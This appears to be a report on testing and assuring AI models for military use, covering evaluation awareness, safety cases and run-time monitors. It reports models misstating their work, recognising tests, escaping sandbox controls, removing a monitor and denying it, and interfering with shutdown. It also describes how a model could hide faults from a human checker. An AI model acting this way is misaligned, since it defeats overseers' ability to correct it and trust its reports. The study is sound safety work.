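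Developers have also found deception in more realistic conditions. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations that resembled real use and found that it sometimes invented facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not done, while its reasoning contradicted its answers. This is much less dramatic than blackmail, but it could do damage in a maintenance office if a model reported checking a log it had never opened.

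Evaluation awareness makes both good and bad behaviour in the contrived scenarios harder to interpret. A model that blackmails an imaginary executive may be playing along with what looks like a story, and might never do so in a real company. A model that refuses may do so because the scenario looks like a test. More realistic scenarios would help with both problems. CNAS recommends that the government build test environments that closely imitate national security systems, much as cyber testers use specially built networks. It also notes that researchers have hardly examined whether military settings make misbehaviour more or less likely.

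### Correcting a test result for recognition

A simple case shows how a system's ability to recognise tests affects a trial result. As before, 2,995 trials without a failure are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials. Now suppose that the system recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them. In the other tests, it fails at the same rate as in real use, *q*, which is the rate the tester wants to know. Assume also that the system never mistakes real use for a test.

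A trial can now produce a failure only if the system does not recognise it, which has a probability of 0.2, and then fails, which has a probability of *q*. The trials have shown that failures in testing are rarer than 0.001, so:

0.2 × *q* < 0.001

*q* < 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005

The system could therefore fail up to five times as often in use as the test seems to show. Only about 599 of the 2,995 trials gave the testers any information, because in the rest the system would have behaved well whatever its failure rate in use. In general, if the system recognises a share *r* of the tests, the tester has to divide the apparent limit by 1 − *r*:

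| Share of tests recognised | Upper limit on failure rate in use after 2,995 successes | Successes needed to show a rate below 0.001 in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 5,990 |
| 80% | 0.005 | 14,978 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 29,956 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 299,572 |
| 100% | No limit | No number is enough |

If the system recognises every test, it could pass a million trials and still fail every time in use, so more testing of the same kind would not reveal the failures.

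Sonnet 4.5's 80 per cent is how often the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested in certain evaluations, so it should not be put straight into this formula. The model may have recognised other tests without saying so, or expressed suspicion and behaved as it would have anyway.

A model may also suspect a test when it is in real use. This makes the test result less misleading, because the model also behaves well for some of its real users. If it suspects a test in a share *f* of real cases, the overall limit becomes 0.001 × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *r*). With *r* at 80 per cent and *f* at 30 per cent, that is 0.0035. If the model suspects a test equally often in tests and in use, no correction is needed. A tester therefore needs to know how well the model can distinguish tests from real use, which is harder to measure than how often it mentions tests.

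An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose that 100 of the 2,995 trials give the system a chance to do serious harm, and that it recognises only those 100 as tests. The overall correction is tiny because the system has recognised only about 3 per cent of the trials, but the trials provide no evidence of how often it would do serious harm if it had a real chance.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

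Car regulators met this problem before AI developers did. Testers measure a car's emissions in the laboratory by running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen engineers wrote software for the company's diesel cars that detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The cars' nitrogen oxide controls worked fully during the test but much less on the road, where the US Environmental Protection Agency found that emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

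Repeating the standard laboratory test would not have helped, because the cars reliably detected it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by using portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within it. The researchers published these results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception to regulators in September 2015, after a year of offering other explanations.

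A few road trips gave better evidence than any number of laboratory tests because the cars' software could not distinguish them from normal driving. Europe has since added road tests to its approval process. AI developers can similarly study how models behave with real users, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5 on conversations resembling real use. But a Volkswagen polluted on almost every trip, whereas a scheming model might misbehave only when it had a rare opportunity to do serious harm. Military testers can't safely wait for such an opportunity during an operation.

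People wrote the code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests, so investigators could find it in the car's software, and there were engineers and managers to question and prosecute. Training could produce similar behaviour in a neural network without anyone intending it, and without a line of code that switches it on.

### The insider in security

Security services have long dealt with people who behave well under examination. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. He knew he was taking a test, so the results were weak evidence of what he did the rest of the time. His bank records helped investigators identify him, and the FBI arrested him in 1994.

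Organisations therefore don't rely on vetting alone. They limit what each employee can reach, require a second person for the most sensitive actions and keep records that employees cannot change. These controls apply to everyone, because the organisation can't be sure who is loyal. The Pentagon's instruction on cyber red teams covers weaknesses that "internal or external actors" could exploit, so a disloyal insider already fits the defence idea of an adversary.

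CNAS compares AI models to insiders with trusted access to AI development, because models now help write training software, generate training data and evaluate later models. A misaligned model with that access could pass its faults on to its successors. CNAS recommends that agencies using advanced models for sensitive work run exercises in which a red team plays the model. The team would get the model's access, such as the ability to read and send emails, and try to do harm without being stopped by the agency's safeguards.

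These exercises test whether an organisation can detect and respond to an attack, so they come closer to Khlaaf's idea of red teaming than probing a model for harmful answers does. They also avoid some of the problems of evaluation awareness, because people play the part of the model, so its ability to recognise tests does not affect the result. But people may not think of everything a model would try, particularly if the model is better than they are at attacking computer networks.

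Researchers can run a model through the same situation a thousand times, read its reasoning and inspect its internal workings. The CIA could do none of this with a human insider like Ames. But Ames was only one employee, whereas if an agency uses the same model in a thousand offices, every copy may have the same hidden fault.

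## Safety cases in defence and in AI laboratories

Passing a test supports a safety claim only if the trials were enough like real use and the system didn't behave differently because it recognised them as trials. Someone has to argue that both conditions hold, and safety engineers write down that argument and its evidence in a safety case. The Ministry of Defence's 2007 standard, quoted by Feakins and colleagues, requires "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment. Alignment researchers adopted the method in 2024, and safety engineers have criticised the results ever since.

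### Claim, argument and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the underwater mine-hunter will not surface beneath a ferry". The *evidence* might be a record of 200 trials in which it never did. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects those trials to the claim. The engineers would have to argue, for instance, that the ferries in the trials were as fast and as quiet as the ones in the harbour, and that nobody has changed the vehicle's software since.

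Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation*, or GSN, which Tim Kelly described in a doctoral thesis at the University of York in 1999. Claims appear as *goals* in rectangles. A *strategy*, in a parallelogram, explains how the engineers have divided a goal into smaller ones. Evidence appears in circles as *solutions*, and a diamond marks a goal that nobody has yet supported. Part of a case for the mine-hunter, written as a list, might look like this:

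- Goal: the vehicle is acceptably safe to use in this harbour.
  - Context: two trained sailors, currents below two knots.
  - Strategy: deal with each hazard in the hazard log.
    - Goal: the vehicle will not surface beneath a vessel.
      - Solutions: results of 200 surfacing trials; analysis of the sonar's blind spots.
    - Goal: a battery fire will not injure the crew.
      - Solutions: fire tests on the battery casing; records of crew drills.
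    - Goal: the crew will not mistake an unsearched area for a cleared one.
      - No solution yet (a diamond in the diagram).

The diamond shows readers where the argument is unfinished, which they could easily miss in two hundred pages of prose.

The *hazard log* is the working record that supports the diagram. It lists each hazard's possible causes, severity, control measures and the person responsible, and whether the hazard is open or closed. If a sailor reports that the vehicle surfaced next to a kayak, someone adds the incident to the log, and the engineers may have to withdraw the claim about surfacing until they know why it happened.

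Engineers are supposed to begin the case during design and keep it up to date until they dispose of the system. A new sonar could invalidate the surfacing trials, and scrapping the vehicle has its own hazards, such as damaged batteries. In practice people neglect this upkeep, and Kelly himself complained in 2008 about cases that had become "shelf-ware".

### From reactors to learned components

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. They suit regulation in which the regulator sets goals and the operator must show how it will meet them. A regulator who instead prescribes the thickness of every pipe needs to know as much about the plant as its designers do, and has to rewrite the rules whenever the design changes. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required safety cases from offshore operators too. The Ministry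 of Defence adopted them for military equipment, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), according to Feakins and colleagues.

Machine learning made safety cases harder to build because nobody writes the rules that a trained component follows. In 2021 researchers at York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a procedure mainly for supervised learning. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the trained model and its installation in the system. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument.

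For the mine-hunter, engineers would start from the hazard of surfacing beneath a vessel. They might work out that the image recogniser has to detect a hull from 50 metres away, and then argue that the training data include enough images of ferries from below at night. AMLAS depends on someone having already analysed the hazards of the whole vehicle, because an engineer who assessed the recogniser alone could not derive the 50-metre requirement.

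The Pentagon has begun to recommend the same approach. Its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems advises testers to organise their results in *assurance cases*, which can cover security and fitness for purpose as well as safety. It also advises them to break each broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support, and to look for *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence is genuine. If every ferry in the 200 trials had a noisy engine, that would be a defeater for the claim about surfacing. The guidebook briefly mentions AMLAS. It warns that assurance cases take a lot of time, can become hard to manage and offer no easy way to calculate overall confidence.

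No programme has to follow this advice. It also doesn't cover business systems or decision aids that take no physical action, so little of it is meant for an office that wants a language model to summarise maintenance logs.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded near Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had accepted a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the previous year.

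Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a duct that carried very hot air from the engines. The original designers had put the duct close to fuel pipes, and engineers who later modified the aircraft for mid-air refuelling gave the fuel another way to reach the duct.

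BAE Systems wrote the safety case between 2001 and 2005. Its engineers considered fuel leaks but rated them improbable, which meant one or two in the life of the fleet. According to the RAF's board of inquiry, maintenance records showed about 40 leaks a year. When BAE presented the work as finished, roughly 40 per cent of the hazards in the log were still open and another 30 per cent had no classification. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed it anyway, and the Ministry's project team did not notice the problem.

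Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for some thirty years. They treated the safety case as a way of documenting this. But the aircraft had been modified, so most of those years were weak evidence that it was safe in 2006. Someone needed to check whether the modifications had made it less safe than its earlier record suggested.

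He also concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger in time to prevent the accident. The accident is therefore a poor argument for giving up safety cases, although critics sometimes use it as one. It shows that a company can follow the form of the method, with a hazard log, an independent adviser and a final signature, and still miss a fire hazard that was plain in the maintenance records.

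### Arguments that a model is safe

In March 2024 Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen proposed safety cases for advanced AI. They were concerned with catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and sorted the possible arguments into four types. A developer worried that a model might attack computer networks could argue as follows:

- *Inability*: the model cannot carry out a serious attack, even when experts help it try.
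- *Control*: it might be able to, but the limits on its access and the people monitoring it would stop an attempt.
- *Trustworthiness*: it could succeed, but it will not try.
- *Deference*: people can no longer judge the question, but AI advisers with a good record judge that the model is safe.

The order matters because developers lose the easiest argument first as models become more capable. A developer can support a claim of inability with ordinary capability evaluations, and for years this was enough. That argument is now failing for cyberattacks. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. A developer in that position has to argue from control or trustworthiness, and good evidence for either is much harder to get.

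In October 2024, Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they do not pose unacceptable risk. A month later, Mikita Balesni, Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues applied the idea to scheming. They set out three main arguments: that a model is incapable of scheming, that it could scheme but not cause serious harm by doing so, and that control measures would prevent such harm even if the model tried to cause it. Evidence that the model is aligned could support any of these. They acknowledged that many of the assumptions needed further research before anyone could rely on them.

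Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in the same year and later published outlines of particular arguments, including one that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks and one based on AI control. Most of this work consists of templates and sketches. These are useful for showing what a developer would have to establish, but they give no assurance about any particular model.

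### What the laboratories publish

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

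OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes several layers of protection around the company's models. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises which protections OpenAI mainly relies on at each stage:

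| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse afterwards |

In Clymer's terms, OpenAI relies on control while it trains a model and increasingly on trustworthiness once it deploys the model. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. An assurance engineer would want to examine the step between the first two rows of the table, when staff give the model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI tests alignment before this step, partly by replaying records of real programming work.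 The model should find these tests harder to recognise than invented scenarios, but the company still has to argue that past programming work resembles what the model will do next.

Anthropic has put more of its effort into risk reports. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its users or its developer in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. The company judged the risk to be very low but not quite negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion but found parts of the reasoning weak. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to make such reports regular.

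A risk report and a safety case can contain the same evidence and much the same argument. But a safety case has to conclude that the system is acceptably safe, whereas a risk report can be good even if it concludes that the risk is high. METR's response also shows that outside review can find weak steps in an argument even when the reviewer agrees with the conclusion.

### The assurance engineers' critique

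Feakins and colleagues think most of this work uses the name "safety case" without the method. They mainly object that developers build a model, test it and then argue that it is safe to deploy because the tests found nothing serious. Clymer and colleagues, for example, focus on deployment decisions and a limited "deployment window". An aircraft manufacturer argues for safety mainly from decisions made throughout the design, and uses tests to support that argument. It does not argue that the aircraft is safe because it didn't crash during tests.

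A similar case for a language model would have to cover what the developer removed from the training data, why it chose its method of rewarding the model, and whether managers had considered the risks of a new architecture before building it. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal by researchers at the AI Security Institute to write separate cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect hazards at another.

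An incident in July 2026 made this complaint more persuasive. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI did not plan to release, so it would never have had a safety case for release.

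OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, applied the company's risk process to externally deployed models and, only in some cases, to internal ones. Its September proposal covers training itself. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge during development. The laboratories and the assurance engineers are now much closer on this point, though an accident seems to have prompted the laboratories' change.

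Another complaint is that the arguments omit steps between the evidence and the claim. One published template attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". If the evidence were that the model failed all 50 tasks in a hacking evaluation, a reader would still need to know whether the tasks cover the attacks that matter, whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and whether the model failed on purpose. The argument should address each question separately, because the answers could differ.

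The third problem is thin hazard analysis. Researchers who start from catastrophe tend to analyse one or two dramatic routes to it and leave out lesser harms, such as the effects of flattery on users, and much of the organisation around the model. Feakins and colleagues read the AI Security Institute's work as suggesting that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems, and they object to this. The Nimrod case supports their objection, because engineers already knew that fuel burns and that the duct was hot, and the failure lay in how three organisations handled that knowledge.

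Feakins and colleagues add that alignment researchers justify using safety cases by their success in other industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers don't use those industries' methods. Their criticism is fair, but it leaves open how much the methods would achieve for AI if applied properly. Their own example of a safety case for a frontier system draws its evidence from published research on various models, so it shows where evidence should go but not that any developer has enough of it.

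### Setting the threshold

Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework for describing a robustness target "set based on a safety case". In their view, this gets the order wrong. A society or its regulators first decide how much risk they will tolerate, risk analysis turns that into a threshold, and a safety case then shows whether the system meets it. A developer that derives the threshold from its own safety case could end up choosing one that its system happens to meet.

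They have a related objection to Anthropic's idea of an "affirmative case" that its models will not undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Anthropic does not quantify how unlikely these outcomes must be or precisely define "undermine" and "catastrophe". Two reviewers could therefore read the same evidence and disagree about whether Anthropic had justified the claim.

Part of the objection to DeepMind may rest on an ambiguous phrase. Engineers do use safety cases to work out targets for individual parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator will tolerate at most one successful misuse of a model a year and the developer expects 10,000 attempts. The safeguards must stop at least 99.99 per cent of them. The developer can properly derive this target from the safety case, but the limit of one a year has to come from somewhere else. If DeepMind meant a derived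 target like the 99.99 per cent, its wording is defensible, though Khlaaf and Myers West would still be right that nobody outside the company had set the limit.

They also criticise DeepMind for treating the safety case as a safeguard in its own right. Writing an argument that a valve is safe doesn't make the valve stronger, though engineers may replace it if they can't complete the argument.

### Replies from the alignment side

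Alignment researchers can accept much of this and still say that the engineers underestimate how little anyone knows about these systems. Austin Long, a doctoral student among York's own assurance researchers, makes this point in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). An assurance engineer begins by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, and then states the conditions in which the system will operate. Long argues that, for a highly capable AI system, both steps run into unsolved problems in *agent foundations*, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them.

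The July incident shows why system boundaries are hard to draw. OpenAI's research environment used an internal service to fetch software components. According to 日本時事新聞, the models wrote files to this service, used it to pass messages between agents that were meant to be separate, and reached the internet through it. An engineer who had drawn the boundary around the models and their isolated environment might have treated the service as ordinary infrastructure outside the system, but the models made it part of the system by using it.

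An assurance engineer could answer that a decent hazard analysis should have included security specialists, who would have asked what a hostile program could do with the service. That is probably true of this service, but it is less clear that specialists could list what a system might do if it can find weaknesses they don't know about. Better hazard analysis therefore doesn't remove Long's problem.

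Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has a different doubt, which would remain even if the science were settled. He argued in 2025 that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, because safety cases can bias people's reasoning. A company under competitive pressure will probably go ahead with a model even if it can't show that the model is safe. If its staff must still argue that it is safe, they will be tempted to persuade themselves. He would prefer them to collect the evidence and say plainly how large they think the risk is.

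What Greenblatt describes is very close to what Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case. Feakins and colleagues see the resemblance and reply that this is "paper safety", a failure their field has long recognised. They add that gathering evidence about risk throughout development is what a proper safety case involves. Khlaaf and Myers West say that engineers already use defeaters to deal with confirmation bias.

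These replies answer the charge that the method has no room for bad news, but they do less to answer Greenblatt's point about incentives. The Nimrod hazard log was designed to record reasons for doubt, and it listed hazards that were still open, yet the people responsible accepted the safety case anyway. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming the safety case a "risk case" to encourage a different attitude. Clymer and colleagues later proposed that reviewers look at risk cases alongside safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence had considered the idea and rejected it.

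A company that would convince itself of an unsound safety case can also convince itself that the risk is low when it writes a risk report, the alternative Greenblatt proposes. The advantage of a risk report is that an honest author can use it to say that the risk is high. The value of either document depends a good deal on whether reviewers such as METR can see the underlying evidence and publish their disagreements.

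### "This model will not deceive its operators"

Suppose a company offers an air force a model to summarise maintenance logs and claims that the model will not deceive its operators. People in defence test and evaluation, safety assurance and AI alignment would handle this claim very differently.

A defence tester would probably set a requirement, such as that the model shall report every fault marked as critical when it summarises a log. After 300 correct summaries, the tester could put an upper limit on the failure rate. The tester would make no claim about deception, because a summary that leaves out a fault looks the same whether the model misread the log or concealed the fault.

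An assurance engineer would also object that the claim doesn't specify who the operators are, what counts as deceiving them or how rare deception has to be. The harm in this office is that an aircraft flies with an unrepaired fault, so the engineer's top-level goal would be that the risk of a bad summary causing this is acceptably low. The engineer would list deception in the hazard log as one possible cause, alongside misread handwriting and missing pages.

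The controls could be fairly simple. A conventional program could check that the summary includes every entry marked critical, and a mechanic could check a sample of the rest. Suppose the model omits an important unmarked fault in one log in 1,000, and the mechanic misses one in ten such faults. If the two failures are independent, a fault gets past both in one log in 10,000.

An alignment researcher would object to the word "independent". A model that misreads handwriting makes mistakes regardless of what the mechanic checks, but one that was concealing faults could learn which summaries the mechanic tends to skip and hide the faults there. The mechanic might then catch almost none of them, and the combined rate would rise back towards one in 1,000, or higher if the model had a reason to leave out more.

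The researcher could support the claim by arguing from inability, that the model cannot plan such a deception, but this is hard to maintain for models that recognise tests and act covertly in some of them. The researcher could also argue from trustworthiness, citing the model's training, its low rate of covert actions and perhaps an inspection of its internal workings. All of this is relevant, but the low rate of covert actions is much weaker evidence if the model behaved well because it detected that researchers were observing it.

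The remaining option is control. Researchers could instruct a copy of the model to hide one serious fault in each of 300 logs, then let the office run its usual checks. If the checks caught 285, they would have missed one attempt in twenty. The result doesn't depend on whether the original model would try to deceive anyone, so the assurance engineer could use it as evidence under the original goal. But the researchers would have to argue that the copy tried as hard and as cleverly as the original might. If the copy deliberately performed badly, the checks would look more effective than they are.

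By this stage the engineer and the researcher would be working on much the same diagram, but they would still have to deal with the note in which the mechanic admits that a repair was never done. The program can't find the note because nobody marked it as critical, and the sample may not include it. The engineer would add a goal stating that the model reports such admissions and, for now, put a diamond beneath it to mark it as undeveloped. Somebody in the air force would then have to decide whether to use the model while that goal is still unsupported.

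## Stopping a system that goes wrong

The air force that wants its maintenance logs summarised has to decide whether to use a model nobody can fully verify. Aircraft engineers have long faced similar decisions about complicated flight software. They often bound the component, which means they let it run but add a simpler system that takes over before the component does harm.

### A trusted monitor for an untrusted controller

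This method is called *run-time assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common form of it, the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

- The *complex controller* normally flies the aircraft. It could be a neural network that nobody has verified.
- The *monitor* tracks the aircraft's state and checks whether it is about to cross a safety limit.
- The *backup controller* continuously works out a safe response to the aircraft's current state.
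- The *switch* passes on the complex controller's commands until the monitor detects an approaching violation, then passes on the backup's commands instead.

Engineers keep the monitor, the backup and the switch simple so that they can verify them. They don't have to verify the complex controller.

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with a system of this kind to stop pilots flying into the ground after blacking out or losing track of their height. The pilot takes the place of the complex controller, and the backup is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up. The switching rule depends on how much height this manoeuvre needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height every second:

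- Rolling level takes one second and uses 125 metres.
- The pull-up accelerates the aircraft at 40 metres per second squared, about four times gravity, which bends its path into a circle of radius 250² / 40, or about 1,563 metres.
- Before the path becomes level, the aircraft loses another 1,563 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 209 metres.
- A margin for errors in the terrain map adds 50 metres.

The monitor therefore has to switch at 384 metres, about three seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. Switching at 1,000 metres would be safer in this dive, but it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they might turn the system off. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), many collision avoidance systems let the pilot fly without interruption until safety is at risk, and the same principle can be used to supervise flight controllers that are hard to verify.

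The method's main attraction is that engineers can protect an aircraft against a fault without knowing its cause. The calculation is the same whether the pilot has fainted or a neural network has made a mistake.

Some designs drop the requirement to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which software checks the controllers' outputs while the system runs. If a safe path stops being available, an aircraft can follow the last one that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. The proof still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

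### What run-time assurance needs

Engineers can use this method only if they can measure how close the system is to an unsafe state. They can measure an aircraft's height, for example, but they have no instrument for determining whether a lorry under a net carries food or missiles.

Stopping a system also requires enough time to react. Three seconds is enough for the fighter, but nobody can recall an email after an agent has sent it to an outsider, so the agent's monitor has to check the email before it is sent.

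The backup action has to be safer than carrying on. For an aircraft about to hit a hill, pulling up is nearly always safer, and a warehouse robot can simply stop. But an air defence battery that holds its fire may let a missile through, so its designers have no backup action that is safe in every case.

Finally, the controller must not be able to work against the monitor. The proofs behind run-time assurance can allow for the worst commands a controller could give, but they assume that it cannot act in any other way, such as by altering the sensors, the terrain map or the switch. This is easy to ensure for an autopilot but harder for a software agent with access to the files and programs around it. The OpenAI agent had that kind of access when it removed a safety monitor, which it then denied doing.

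### The Pentagon's duty to keep an off switch

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, *governable*, requires the department to design AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The principle does not specify whether a person or an automatic monitor should do this, so an operator with a switch and a ground-collision avoidance system could both satisfy it.

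Weapons are also subject to *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A weapon that can't keep to these limits must end the attack or get more input from its operator. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover the underwater mine-hunter or the model that summarises logs.

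"Appropriate levels" does not mean that a person must approve every shot. An analysis in Just Security explains that the Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. A person chooses the targets for a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator-supervised weapon can choose its own targets, but an operator can intervene. The directive allows all three kinds, though some weapons need extra approval from senior officials.

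Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 edition missed a chance to clarify language inherited from the 2012 edition. Some vagueness is reasonable, since defending a ship against a missile leaves less time for human judgement than choosing a building to bomb. But the phrase is a poor requirement by the Pentagon's own standards, because a tester cannot check it until someone decides what is appropriate for a particular weapon.

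The directive was still current policy in mid-2026, when The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, described it as the principle the United States operates under. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put the phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Putting it into law would make the duty harder to remove, because the department can rewrite its own directive but not a statute.

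### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Both Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 had human crews. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning from a mission. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery. The crew checked for an identification signal, received none and fired.

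A British military inquiry published in 2004 concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed and that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The battery also lacked much of its communications equipment, so the crew had little outside information to check the computer against.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the computer reported an incoming ballistic missile and a commander ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

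The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach was designed for heavy missile attacks. But in the main phase of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had recognised every missile and mistaken only one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, about ten of its nineteen alarms would still have been false.

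Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of roughly one in 20,000. To show in advance that the rate was lower than this, testers would have needed about 60,000 independent trials with friendly aircraft, all without a mistake. Few test programmes could run that many, so the Army relied on crews to catch the errors.

Putting a person in charge of a switch helps only if they can tell when to use it, and the crews were in a poor position to judge. They saw the threat through the same radar and software that had misclassified it, they had little time, and holding fire could have killed them if the computer was right. A ground-collision monitor has better information because it compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map that doesn't depend on the pilot's judgement.

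### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

The Patriot computer did not resist being switched off, but alignment researchers also consider systems that might. They call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). A system that is switched off can usually do less towards its goal, so a system that chooses actions by how well they serve its goal may have a reason to prevent shutdown, even if it has no fear of death or instinct for survival.

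Suppose a program plans the mine-hunter's route by choosing the plan with the highest expected score, where each mine found counts as one point. The program predicts that the mine-hunter will find ten more mines if it keeps running, but there is a 50% chance that the operator is about to stop it. Leaving the stop button alone therefore scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If disabling the button takes as long as finding one mine, that plan scores 9 points, so the program chooses it.

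The programmers could try to fix this by awarding points for being stopped. If they award 12, the program scores more by getting itself stopped than by finding the ten mines. If they award exactly 10, leaving the button alone scores 10 points whether or not the operator presses it, and disabling it scores only 9. Making the two outcomes score the same is called *utility indifference*. It removes the program's reason to interfere with the button, but gives the program no reason to keep it working. If the button broke and repairing it meant finding one fewer mine, the program would leave it broken.

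Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to leave its shutdown button alone, repair its safeguards or report that they are broken, avoid deceiving its programmers, and pass these properties on to any system it builds. None of the proposals they examined met all these conditions.

Another approach makes the system uncertain about its goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that a machine can then have a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 points or minus 20, and only the operator knows which. Going ahead is worth minus 5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Letting the operator decide is worth 5 on average, because the operator will allow the good plan and stop the bad one. The advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain the plan is good, or if the operator makes too many mistakes.

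Language models don't work like this route planner. Their developers train them on text, human feedback and tasks, and don't give them a formula that scores every plan. The argument shows that certain designs would have a reason to resist shutdown, but only experiments can show whether trained models do.

### Shutdown experiments since 2025

In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research, a non-profit group in California, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. In a later paper, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade reported that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 also interfered, at rates of up to 97 per cent in some conditions.

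Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused, because they had instructions both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When the researchers repeated the experiment and told the models that the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared. In Palisade's own tests of different wordings, clearer instructions generally reduced the interference but did not always eliminate it.

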